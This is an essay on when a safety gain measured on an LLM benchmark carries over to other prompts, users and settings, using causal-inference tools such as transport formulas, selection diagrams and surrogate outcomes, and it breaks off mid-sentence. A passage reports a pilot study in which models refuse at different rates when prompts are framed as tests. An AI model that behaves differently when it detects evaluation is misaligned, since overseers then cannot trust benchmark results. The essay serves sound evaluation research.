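# When a safety improvement on one benchmark carries over to other prompts and users

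## A safety gain as an effect on a population of prompts

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for judging the responses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use these benchmarks to estimate how often their models help with harmful requests, produce abuse or otherwise respond in ways the developers want to prevent. The share of unsafe responses on a benchmark may fall after a developer retrains a model or changes the instructions and filters around it. People who rely on that result usually want to know how the model will behave when other users type other prompts, perhaps in another language or with the model connected to other software.

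Social scientists call this the problem of external validity. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, define it as the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other target populations. For experiments, the question is whether a causal finding holds for a stated target. A benchmark comparison of two models is a small experiment, because it measures how replacing one model with the other changes the rate of unsafe responses. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) concludes that a causal claim about a target must meet causal requirements, even if there is general evidence that the result is robust.

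### The gain on one prompt and on many

A prompt population is a probability distribution over prompts and the settings in which a model receives them. The source population is the one the benchmark's prompts are drawn from, and the target population is the one a claim is about. A model's unsafe rate on a population is the share of its responses that a stated scoring method labels unsafe. The safety gain is the old model's unsafe rate minus the new model's on the same population, so a positive gain means fewer unsafe responses.

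Suppose a benchmark contains direct requests, which state a harmful aim openly, and indirect requests, which hide one inside a story, a role-play or an innocent-looking task.

| Kind of request | Share of benchmark | Old model's unsafe rate | New model's unsafe rate | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Indirect | 20% | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | 24% | 8.8% | 15.2 points |

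The headline gain of 15.2 percentage points is a weighted average, and direct requests supply 14.4 of those points. The new model gains 18 percentage points on direct requests and 4 on indirect ones. In relative terms, it removes nine tenths of the unsafe responses to direct requests and one tenth of those to indirect ones. A change that is constant on one of these scales will generally not be constant on the other, so anyone claiming that the gain has "the same size" elsewhere needs to say which scale they mean. The scale used here is percentage points.

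The standard vocabulary for such effects comes from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, who built on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Each unit in a study has two potential responses: the value that would appear if the unit received the treatment, and the value that would appear if it received the control. The causal effect on the unit is the difference between them. Here the unit is a prompt, the control is the old model and the treatment is the new one. A language model samples its responses and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the natural potential outcome is a probability. Write a(x) for the probability that the old model's response to prompt x earns an unsafe label, and b(x) for the same probability under the new model. The gain on that prompt is

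g(x) = a(x) − b(x),

and the safety gain on a population is the average of g(x) over its prompts, each weighted by how often it occurs. (The subtraction runs the opposite way from Holland's, so that an improvement comes out positive.) Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A safety gain is therefore never a property of the new model alone. The same model can show a large gain over a careless predecessor and almost none over a careful one.

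Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe both potential responses on the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. In everyday life people often get round the problem, as when someone flicks a light switch and concludes that it controls the light. Two assumptions justify that conclusion. Temporal stability means that the response to the control condition does not depend on when it is applied. Causal transience means that the first exposure leaves nothing behind that would alter the second response. Pupils and patients rarely satisfy both assumptions. A prompt comes very close, since it is text that stays the same after a model has processed it. A developer can send it to the old model and then the new one, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the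 noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts prompts with people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, and with medical treatments, which nobody can undo.

A chat product that stores memories of past conversations violates transience, and a provider that updates a model behind an unchanged name violates stability. Conversations of several turns are also a problem, because the user's second message depends on the first reply, so the two models soon face different prompts. The advantage also disappears when the outcome is something a person does after reading the response. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) studies chatbots and recommendation systems whose operators log a response that the system could have shown but did not. The log can include that response's features but not a user's reaction to it, because no user saw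 it.

Where the scorer needs only the text of the response, running both models on the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Some prompts elicit unsafe responses from almost any model and others from almost none, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing lowers the variance of the estimated difference by twice the covariance of the two models' expected scores, divided by the number of prompts. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, Wang calculates that a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

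A language model developer has the advantage of testing both models on every prompt, so no imbalance between a treated group and an untreated group can explain the gain. Most of the remaining difficulty is in working out which other prompts and settings the result covers.

Error bars settle a small part of that. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population", and the standard error describes how much the result would vary across other draws. If the benchmark above had 1,000 independent prompts and one response per prompt from each model, even the unpaired formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 18 points. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists sufficient conditions for this kind of inference: the data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are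 enough of them.

All three can fail in practice. If a developer trained the new model on the benchmark's own prompts, the benchmark result reveals little about the model's behaviour on unseen ones. Prompts that come in families, such as one request in several translations, carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. And when people wrote or collected a benchmark's prompts by hand, the source population is only assumed, and nobody has sampled from it.

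Even a sound interval covers only the source population. If most requests in deployment are indirect, the gain there could be 6.8 points, far below the interval's lower end. Another ten thousand prompts in the old proportions would narrow the interval around 15.2 points without revealing this difference.

### Four different claims about another population

Someone who says that a benchmark result generalizes may mean any of four things, and some can easily be true while others are false. They may mean that a model's unsafe rate will be the same elsewhere, that the gain will be the same size, or only that the gain will have the same sign, so that the new model is still safer. If they are comparing several models, they may mean that the ranking will be the same.

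Suppose the developer has an alternative fix that lowers the unsafe rate from 20% to 8% on direct requests and from 40% to 28% on indirect ones. Suppose also that the proportions reverse in deployment, to 20% direct and 80% indirect requests, while each model's unsafe rate on each kind of request does not change.

| Model | Unsafe rate on benchmark | Unsafe rate in deployment | Gain on benchmark | Gain in deployment |
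|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 24% | 36% | | |
| New model | 8.8% | 29.2% | 15.2 points | 6.8 points |
| Alternative fix | 12% | 24% | 12 points | 12 points |

All three unsafe rates rise, so no score carries over. The new model's gain shrinks by more than half but is still a gain. The alternative's unsafe rate doubles, but its gain stays the same because it lowers the unsafe rate by 12 points on both kinds of request. Holland calls this a constant effect and notes that researchers can partly check for it by estimating the effect within subgroups. The effect is not constant if the subgroup estimates differ, but it may be if they agree.

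The ranking of the two candidates reverses between the benchmark and deployment. The new model beats the alternative by 3.2 points on the benchmark but loses to it by 5.2 points in deployment. A developer who chose by benchmark score would release the worse model, even though both improve on the old one, as the benchmark indicated.

The new model's gain is positive on both these direct and indirect requests, so it is positive on any mixture of them. The gain can turn negative only if the target includes prompts or settings where the new model does worse than the old. Suppose the unsafe rate on tasks with web access rose from 5% to 9%. A target consisting of such tasks would show a loss of 4 points, and a benchmark without them would not reveal it. The gain can also shrink when the new model's score stays the same. If the new model scored 8.8% again on customer-service chats where the old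 model already scored 9%, the gain would be only 0.2 points.

Some of the claims imply others. If each model's unsafe rate is unchanged in the target, so is the gain, and an unchanged gain keeps its sign. With only two models, the sign of the gain and the ranking are the same claim. With three or more, the signs of the gains are not enough to determine the full ranking, as the alternative fix illustrates.

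Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that classifiers' absolute scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers, do not transfer reliably to other datasets, but that their ranking does. The stable ranking helps in choosing the better classifier, but it should not count as evidence of how much better that classifier will be on another dataset. Safety fixes may not transfer even this regularly, since a fix may target one kind of request and barely affect another.

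The political scientists Egami and Hartman draw a related distinction between generalizing the magnitude of an effect and generalizing its sign. A policy maker weighing costs against benefits needs to know the magnitude. The sign is enough for testing a theory that predicts only a direction. Generalizing the sign requires weaker assumptions, and researchers can test whether it generalizes by combining several deliberately varied studies. A developer deciding whether to replace an old model may need only the sign of the safety gain. To decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the new model at all, the developer needs that model's unsafe rate in the target population. Even an accurate estimate of the gain gives that rate only if the developer also knows the old model's unsafe rate there.

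### Populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts

A target can differ from the source in several respects at once, and social scientists have long classified these differences. Findley and colleagues trace the distinction between internal validity (whether the study found a real effect) and external validity to a 1957 article by Donald Campbell. In 1963, Campbell and Julian Stanley developed it into an influential typology of threats to experiments. Later writers added and renamed categories. Lee Cronbach's version, for instance, lists units, treatments, outcomes and settings, and Findley and colleagues add mechanisms and time.

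Egami and Hartman restate the classical typology in terms of potential outcomes, which lets them attach a precise assumption to each of four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends nearly the same list (persons, settings, treatments and outcomes) for trials that measure how AI systems affect their users.

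Despite this long history, few studies examine external validity in detail. Egami and Hartman found that, in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019, 11% of experimental studies and 13% of observational studies of causal effects formally analyzed external validity in the main text. No study of either type discussed the conditions under which generalization would be credible. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from twelve journals across the social sciences. Roughly 65% mentioned external validity at least indirectly, but only a handful gave it its own section.

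Populations are the most familiar dimension. In a human trial, the worry is that volunteers differ from everyone else. Egami and Hartman assume that, once the researcher adjusts for recorded characteristics of the units, entry into the study is unrelated to how strongly the treatment affects a unit. This holds if units are sampled at random or if the effect is the same for everyone. In a benchmark the units are prompts, and the assumption can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the benchmark includes only prompts on which the old model failed in a trial run. Selection then depends on the old model's behaviour, and the gain on the included prompts will tend to exceed the gain on the discarded ones, even when all of them are labelled "direct". Adjusting the shares of direct and indirect requests would not fix this.

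The assumption about treatments is that the treatment studied has the same average effect as the one the target will receive. Egami and Hartman's example is a door-to-door canvassing programme that may work less well when less experienced organizations run it. For a safety gain, the treatment is the model change as deployed. A company may test a full-size model and serve a compressed one, or test with one set of standing instructions and let its business customers write their own.

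A safety gain may also be credited to the wrong part of the treatment. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) invent a study in which postcards threatening fines bring more people to jury duty than plain reminders do. The imaginary researchers conclude that "enforcement messages" raise turnout, but the threatening cards also carried a longer text, and the length may have caused the increase. A developer who credits new safety training for a gain has the same problem if the new model also ran with longer instructions during the test. If the deployed product drops those instructions, some of the gain may disappear.

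For outcomes, the assumption is that the effect on the measured outcome equals the effect on the outcome of interest. On a benchmark, the measured outcome is the safety label that the scorer (the judge, rubric and threshold) assigns to a response. The outcome of interest may be whether a real person obtained usable help with something harmful. Scoring errors don't distort the gain if they raise or lower both models' unsafe rates by the same amount, but they do if the new model writes in a style that the scorer marks more leniently. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists a difference between the raters in a laboratory evaluation and those in the target setting as a threat to external validity. Egami and Hartman regard treatments and outcomes as the hardest dimensions to correct afterwards, and advise designing the study so that both resemble the target as closely as possible.

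The political scientists' last question is how the effect on the same unit changes from one context to another. A person might respond differently to a canvasser in Miami in 2015 than in New York in 2020. A prompt might lead to different behaviour when the model can browse the web, or when it has already exchanged thirty messages with the user. Egami and Hartman assume that context affects outcomes only through features the researcher has measured, which is called the contextual exclusion restriction. Under this assumption, if two settings share those features, the effect on a given unit is the same in both. Randomization cannot make the assumption true, so the researcher has to defend it using knowledge of the subject.

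The treatment must also not affect the measured features. This rules out some features that seem to describe the setting, such as conversation length, because a model that refuses more often may cause longer conversations as users argue or rephrase.

Saying that a benchmark "has external validity" means little, because a study may do well on one dimension of external validity and badly on another. Egami and Hartman argue that no experiment is valid for every target, and that both authors and critics should name the target they have in mind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends that a study specify the population, task, organizational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence a wider claim would need.

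### Telling a population difference from a context difference

Classifying a feature such as a prompt's language as part of the population or the context can seem arbitrary. Egami and Hartman decide by whether the feature varies within the study. If an experiment on voter turnout takes place in a single Florida district that one party always wins, whether the result holds in a competitive district is a question about context, because the experiment contains no competitive districts. If the experiment instead covers all of Florida, including both safe and competitive districts, competitiveness becomes a population variable. Researchers can then estimate the effect in each type of district, but they remain uncertain how common each type is in the target.

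By this test, language is a context feature of an English-only benchmark and a population feature of a multilingual one. In the running example, the benchmark includes both direct and indirect requests, so the developer knows the gain for each: 18 points for direct requests and 4 points for indirect ones. If the target population differs only in its proportions of the two, the developer can calculate the gain there with a transport formula, which weights each benchmark gain by that type of request's share of the target. If the benchmark had contained only direct requests, the developer would have measured the 18-point gain and learned nothing about the gain on indirect requests.

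Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between covariate shift and concept shift. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of the outcome for any given input stays the same. In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the outcome for a given input changes. Moving from 80% direct requests to 20% is covariate shift. Concept shift occurs if exactly the same prompts lead to more unsafe responses once the model has access to email.

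The two vocabularies do not match exactly. A different scorer or a different version of the model can also produce concept shift, but Egami and Hartman would classify the first as a change in outcomes and the second as a change in treatments. The machine-learning terms also describe outcomes, whereas a gain is a difference between two outcomes. If a new setting raised both models' unsafe rates by 10 points on every kind of request, each model would undergo concept shift, but the gain would still be 15.2 points. The gain on a given prompt changes only if the shift affects the two models differently.

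Deploying a model can itself cause a shift. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that introducing a predictive model into a decision process can cause concept shift even when the inputs do not change. With chatbots, the inputs might change too. Users may try indirect requests when the new model refuses their direct ones, which would increase the share of requests on which the new model is weakest.

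Concept shift becomes hard even to define when the target contains cases that the source lacks. Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure compares the outcome for an input in the source with the outcome for the same input in the target. If an input never occurs in the source, the source data are compatible with any outcome for it, so the comparison is arbitrary. They instead match each target case with nearby source cases and compare those. This gives a definite number, but one that depends on how nearness is measured. For an English benchmark and a Zulu target, someone would have to decide which English prompts count as near each Zulu prompt.

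A more direct remedy is to vary the missing feature. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varies whether a prompt looks like part of a test, which most benchmarks hold constant. It tested 20 items in evaluation, deployment and neutral framings, with 840 trials per model. For an instruction-tuned model, the evaluation framing raised the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.6 over the neutral framing. For a base model, which has not had instruction tuning, the evaluation framing made no difference, but the deployment framing raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7. The study is a pilot with few items, and it measures refusals, not safety gains. Still, the framings changed the two models' odds of refusal by different amounts, and a difference like this would make a safety gain depend on the setting.

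Varying one feature of the setting is feasible, but varying all of them together is much harder. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows this with microcredit experiments, using six countries to predict the effect of small loans in a seventh. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis has nine terms for features of the lending environment, such as interest rates and loan sizes. Recruiting more households in the six countries would make each national estimate more precise but would not add comparisons between environments.

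Their reasoning also applies to models. Suppose a developer finds a gain of 15.2 points in single exchanges without tools and 3.2 points in long conversations with tools. The developer cannot tell from these results how much of the 12-point drop comes from the tools and how much from the length, so the gain in single exchanges with tools is unknown without further assumptions. If the developer assumes that the effects of tools and length add up, and that neither changes the gain by more than 10 points, that gain lies between 5.2 and 13.2 points. Testing single exchanges with tools would narrow this range, but testing more prompts in the two original settings would not.

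Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined how much of the difference between studies comes from recorded features of their populations. They used 680 studies at 65 sites, in which laboratories had repeated the same psychological experiments as faithfully as they could. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for participants' age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The prediction intervals missed the actual results too often, so the recorded characteristics did not account for all the variation between sites. But on a standardized scale, the unexplained shift was often smaller than the shift in recorded characteristics. The recorded difference between two sites can therefore help to bound the unexplained one. Jin and colleagues limit this finding to cases like theirs, where experimenters try to keep the sites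 alike. A benchmark of isolated prompts and a product with tools, memory and paying users differ by design, so a developer cannot count on the same pattern between them.

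## When causal theory allows a result to be carried over

In the running example, the developer could recalculate the gain for a new mixture of requests because the gain on each kind of request stayed the same. In a real case, someone has to justify that assumption. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out which assumptions are enough for a result to carry over. In their method, the researcher draws the assumptions as a graph and uses it to check whether they suffice. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they complain that writers on the subject mostly list "threats", meaning things that could go wrong, and rarely state the conditions under which a result would carry over. They suggest this is because citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, whereas stating an explicit assumption attracts criticism.

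### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable gets its value from a mechanism, which is a function of the variables with arrows into it and of background factors outside the graph. Leaving out an arrow is a claim about the world, since it means that one variable has no direct effect on another. For the benchmark, let X be the model version, Z the form of the request (direct or indirect) and Y the safety label. Arrows run from X to Y and from Z to Y. No arrow runs from Z to X, because the developer sends every prompt to both models. (In the earlier formulas x was a prompt. Here it is a value of X, so it means the old model or the new one.)

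The expression do(x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x and leaves every other mechanism alone. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of outcome y after that intervention, while P(y|x) is the probability of y among the cases where X happened to equal x. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give an example of how the two come apart. A router, the software that chooses a model for each request, may send harder requests to a larger model. The larger model can then look worse in the logs merely because its requests were harder. On a benchmark the developer chooses the model, so the results measure P(y|do(x)) directly, and the safety gain is

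P(unsafe|do(old)) − P(unsafe|do(new)).

Researchers also use a rule called d-separation to read off the graph which variables are independent once the values of others are known. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path with an arrow pointing to the next or previous one, such as a common cause or an intermediate step. The set also blocks the path if two arrows on the path point into the same variable and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its effects. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set.

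Collisions are the surprising case, because knowing the value at a collision creates a dependence between its causes. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one coin landed tails, and then sees that one landed heads, knows that the other landed tails.

### Marking where two populations may differ

A selection diagram is a causal graph for two populations at once. Pearl and Bareinboim start from the graph that source and target share and add nodes labelled S. An arrow runs from an S node into every variable whose mechanism, or whose background factors, might differ between the populations. Moving from source to target then amounts to changing the value of S. With an asterisk for the target,

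P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*).

When a researcher draws no arrow from an S node to a variable, they assume that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. A cautious researcher could avoid these assumptions by drawing an arrow from S to every variable, but the source experiments would then be useless because the researcher could not assume that the populations share any mechanism.

Four definitions follow from this:

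- An effect is *transportable* if P*(y|do(x)) has a single value that anyone could compute from source experiments, source observations and target observations, in every causal model that fits the diagram.
- It is *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations, so that no adjustment is necessary.
- It is *trivially transportable* if target observations alone determine it.
- A set of variables T is *S-admissible* if Y is independent of S given T and X, in the diagram without the arrows into X.

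If T is S-admissible, then once we know the model version and T, learning which population a prompt came from gives no further information about the label.

S-admissibility is a slightly stricter condition than a safety gain needs. It requires each model's unsafe rate to be the same in both populations given T, but the gain stays the same even when a shift changes both rates equally. In *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019), Egami and Hartman make a weaker assumption about populations. They require only that, given a set of features, the gain on a prompt is unrelated to whether the prompt is in the study, and they call such a set a *separating set*. Every S-admissible set of prompt features meets this condition for the average gain, but a separating set need not be S-admissible.

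### Deriving the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's leading example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect in every age group. New Yorkers are older on average, and nobody has run the trial in New York. The diagram has a single S node, which points to age (Z). The derivation takes three steps. The first splits the New York result by age, which the rules of probability always permit:

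P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x)).

Giving people a treatment does not change their age, so the second factor no longer needs do(x):

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) P*(z).

Finally, age is S-admissible, because the only path from S to the outcome runs through it. The age-specific results are therefore the same in both cities, and the Los Angeles figures can replace the unknown New York ones:

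P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z).

In this formula, called the transport formula, the first factor comes from the trial and the second from the New York census. Demographers have used the same calculation for a century and call it standardization. Pearl and Bareinboim identified the condition under which it gives the right answer.

On the benchmark, the form of the request corresponds to age. Suppose the target has 10% direct and 90% indirect requests and is otherwise the same as the source. The old model's unsafe rate on the target is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38%, and the new model's is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 36% = 32.6%. The gain falls from 15.2 points to 5.4. The developer can calculate this by counting the direct and indirect requests in the target, without scoring any responses from it.

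### A topic label as a proxy for form

In the second example, the researchers have not recorded age. They have recorded language proficiency, which depends on age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Proficiency differs between the two cities, and there are two possible reasons. New Yorkers might be the same age as Angelenos but acquire their language skills earlier. In that case the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and adjusting for proficiency would be a mistake. Or New Yorkers might be older, in which case the Los Angeles result is wrong for New York. Reweighting by proficiency will not generally correct it, because a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may still differ in age.

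A topic label can be a proxy of the same kind. Suppose nobody has recorded whether each request is direct or indirect, but an automatic tagger has labelled each prompt "technical" or "general". The models never see the label. The tagger marks 60% of direct requests as technical but only 10% of indirect ones, because the story around an indirect request hides its technical vocabulary. Half of the benchmark's prompts are then labelled technical. The gain is 17.44 points on those prompts and 12.96 on the rest, only because direct requests are more common among the prompts labelled technical.

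Now suppose that only 15% of prompts in the target are labeled technical. A stricter tagger, which labels 18% of direct and 3% of indirect requests as technical, would produce that share if 80% of requests were still direct and 20% indirect. The original tagger would produce the same share if 90% of requests were indirect.

| Why technical labels are rarer | Share labelled technical | Gain after reweighting by label | True gain |
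|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter tagger, 80% direct requests | 15% | 13.6 points | 15.2 points |
| Same tagger, 10% direct requests | 15% | 13.6 points | 5.4 points |

Reweighting by label gives the wrong answer in both cases, and the developer cannot tell from the label shares which row is true. Scoring some of the old model's responses in the target would distinguish the two rows, because the old model's unsafe rate would be 24% with the stricter tagger and 38% with the changed requests. If the label were unrelated to form, prompts with either label would show the average gain of 15.2 points. Reweighting by topic would then give 15.2 for every target, including the one where the gain is 5.4. A developer could adjust for topic, see the result barely change, and wrongly conclude that the gain is stable.

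### Refusal as a step between model and label

The third example concerns a variable that the treatment itself changes, such as a biomarker on the way from a drug to a disease. Doctors often use one as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow or expensive outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim mention cholesterol and heart disease. Suppose the populations differ only in how the biomarker responds to the drug. The weights then have to depend on the treatment:

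P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x).

In this example, P*(z|x) comes from observing the target, and it can replace P*(z|do(x)) because the drug and the biomarker have no hidden common cause.

For a chatbot, the natural intermediate step is whether the model refuses. This example covers only direct requests and assumes that refusals are never unsafe. On the benchmark, the old model answers 40% of these requests and half of its answers are unsafe, so its unsafe rate is 20%. The new model answers 10% and a fifth of its answers are unsafe, so its unsafe rate is 2%. In the target setting, where a business customer has added instructions urging the model to be helpful, the old model answers 60% of direct requests and the new one answers 30%. If the unsafe share of each model's answers stays the same, the unsafe rates become 30% and 6%, and the gain rises from 18 percentage points to 24.

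To get those figures, the developer runs both models on the target's prompts, under the customer's instructions, and counts refusals. This is cheaper than asking experts whether each answer would help someone cause harm. It also measures P*(z|do(x)) directly, so the formula no longer requires that the treatment and the intermediate step have no hidden common cause.

Pooling direct and indirect requests would make the calculation wrong. Form affects both whether a model refuses and whether its answer is unsafe, so arrows from form and from S both point to refusal. By the rule for collisions, knowing whether the model refused then links S to the label through form, even if both populations have the same mixture of forms. For example, if the customer's instructions mainly lead a model to answer direct requests it would otherwise refuse, direct requests will account for a larger share of its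 answers in the target, and the unsafe share differs between forms. Recording form as well as refusal blocks this path. The 24-point figure could fail for the same reason even within direct requests, because the requests that a model answers only when urged to be helpful may well be the riskier ones.

Surrogates have a further weakness when developers use them to choose between systems. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat an LLM judge's score as a surrogate for a more expensive verdict. They learned how to convert scores into verdicts on one system and then checked the conversion on four others, using the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It held for three of them. For the fourth, which they had made deliberately unhelpful, the average verdict was 0.31 lower than the converted scores implied. The prompts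 were identical, so no reweighting of prompts could have corrected the error. (Their expensive verdict came from GPT-5, so the experiment compares AI judges with each other and does not involve human raters.)

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves more generally that even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate within every experiment, the size of its effect on the surrogate may reveal nothing about the direction of its effect on the outcome across experiments. This can happen if the link between surrogate and outcome differs between interventions. For example, one safety fix might add refusals to dangerous requests, while another adds refusals to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both fixes raise the refusal rate on a loosely written benchmark, but only the first makes users safer.

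### When no calculation can succeed

All three formulas come from do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x) when the graph has the required independence. An effect is transportable if these rules can turn P(y|do(x), s) into an expression in which no term contains both S and a do-operator. The terms with a do-operator can then be estimated from experiments in the source, and those with S from observing the target.

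Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that this method is complete, meaning that their algorithm returns a correct transport formula whenever one exists. If it fails, the diagram contains a structure called an s-hedge, and no other method could succeed from the same diagram and the same kinds of data. This result allows the mechanisms to be any functions. A researcher who is willing to assume more, for example that two influences add together, can sometimes transport an effect that the algorithm rejects.

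The smallest diagram in which a result cannot be carried over has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden common cause U of both, and an S node pointing to Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two worlds that cannot be told apart using any of the permitted data. U is a fair coin toss, and X copies it unless someone intervenes. In the source, Y occurs in both worlds only when X and U differ. In the target, Y occurs only when X and U agree in the first world, and always occurs in the second. Without intervention, X and U always agree, so Y always occurs in the target in both worlds. But if an experimenter sets X to 1 in the target, Y occurs half the time in the first world and always in the second.

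A product can have this structure. Suppose a company gives its models access to email, which the benchmark lacked, and this changes how often the same request ends in an unsafe outcome. Suppose its router also chooses between the old and new models using signs of risk that the log omits. The benchmark then contains no evidence about behaviour with email, and the log mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the router. More benchmark prompts or log entries would not help, but the company could measure the gain in the product itself by assigning requests to the two models at random, which removes the hidden common cause.

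### Adjusting for the whole input

Language models have an adjustment variable with no counterpart in human trials, which is the whole input, W. This is everything in the model's context window (the company's standing instructions, earlier turns, retrieved documents and the user's latest message). The argument for adjusting on W relies on the definitions above, not on any experiment. If the model's weights and sampling settings are fixed, the probability of each response given W is the same whether a benchmark author or a paying customer supplied W. If the same scorer then labels the response using only W and the response, every path from S to Y passes through W. W is therefore S-admissible, and the transport formula holds with W in place of Z.

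This result is strong because nothing outside the input reaches the model, whereas two patients with identical records can still differ in something nobody recorded. The argument also holds for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, since it can only detect the test from its input. The formula covers every language and topic because these are properties of the text.

The formula requires each model's unsafe rate on the inputs that occur in the target, but few of those inputs will be in the benchmark. Short messages do sometimes recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that 7.3% of Chatbot Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Removing duplicates cut an average of 20% of the prompts between November 2024 and April 2025. But those figures compare prompts within one website and include only single-turn conversations. Even when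 two users type the same words, standing instructions, dates and conversation histories make the whole inputs differ.

Other sources suggest that patterns recur more often than exact texts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, contains templates that reappear with minor changes, one of them in as many as 81,196 conversations. According to *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025), storing replies to reuse when an identical prompt arrives saves little, because trivial differences between prompts prevent a match.

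If the developer can obtain a random sample of the target's inputs, they can run both models on it, score the responses and average the gain, without needing a transport formula. No such sample is available before launch, or where privacy rules keep the logs closed, so the developer has to use a coarser summary of each input, such as its form, language or length. Different inputs can share the same summary, so the developer can use the benchmark to estimate unsafe rates for each one. But the summaries may leave out a moderator, a feature on which the size of the gain depends.

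Suppose half the benchmark's indirect requests are role-plays, with a gain of 7 points, and half are multi-step tasks, with a gain of 1, which average to the 4 points in the running example. If the target has 10% direct requests and all its indirect requests are multi-step tasks, the true gain is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 points. Adjusting for form alone would still give 5.4.

The same trade-off arises in studies of people. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, point out that recording more characteristics makes an adjustment more believable but makes it harder to find comparable cases in both groups. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study cases where the treatment is an attribute of a document, such as its politeness. The conflict is acute here because the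 full text completely reveals the treatment, so no two identical texts can differ in it. They train a representation of the text that keeps what is necessary for the adjustment and drops what only reveals the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) warns that a representation rich enough for the adjustment may also recover the treatment exactly. By analogy, a good summary of prompts would keep the features that change the gain and drop those, such as formatting habits, that only reveal where a prompt came from.

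A summary satisfies Egami and Hartman's condition if it includes either every feature on which the gain depends (the moderators) or every feature that influenced which prompts entered the benchmark. Only a developer who controls the sampling can use the second option. If the developer draws prompts at random from the target's own direct and indirect requests, but takes too many direct ones, then form (direct or indirect) is a sufficient summary, because role-plays and multi-step tasks will appear among the indirect requests in their natural proportions even if nobody recorded the distinction. When people wrote the benchmark by hand, nobody knows everything that influenced which prompts it contains, so the developer has to find the moderators instead.

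### Tools, later turns and different scorers

The whole-input argument covers a single response, but an agent with tools produces many. Frauen and colleagues describe such a system as a sequence in which a query leads to actions, each action produces an intermediate output, and the whole sequence determines the outcome. When an agent reads a web page, the page's text joins its input. Each further response still depends only on the input at that point, so the argument holds at every step. But the later inputs depend on which model is running, because the two models may open different pages. The derivation of the transport formula dropped do(x) from the weights because the treatment does not affect Z. That step is invalid for these later inputs, so the calculation has to use treatment-dependent weights, as with refusals.

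The tools may also differ. A command to send an email may do nothing in a test environment but reach a real person in the product. If the unsafe outcome is the delivery of the email, an S node points to the outcome as well as to the input, so knowing the whole input no longer makes the two populations equivalent.

Conversations raise the same problem with people in place of tools. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that inputs may depend on user choices, model responses, interface design and workflow. Write w₁ and w₂ for the whole inputs at two successive turns, and r₁ and r₂ for the replies. The probability of a particular conversation in the target is

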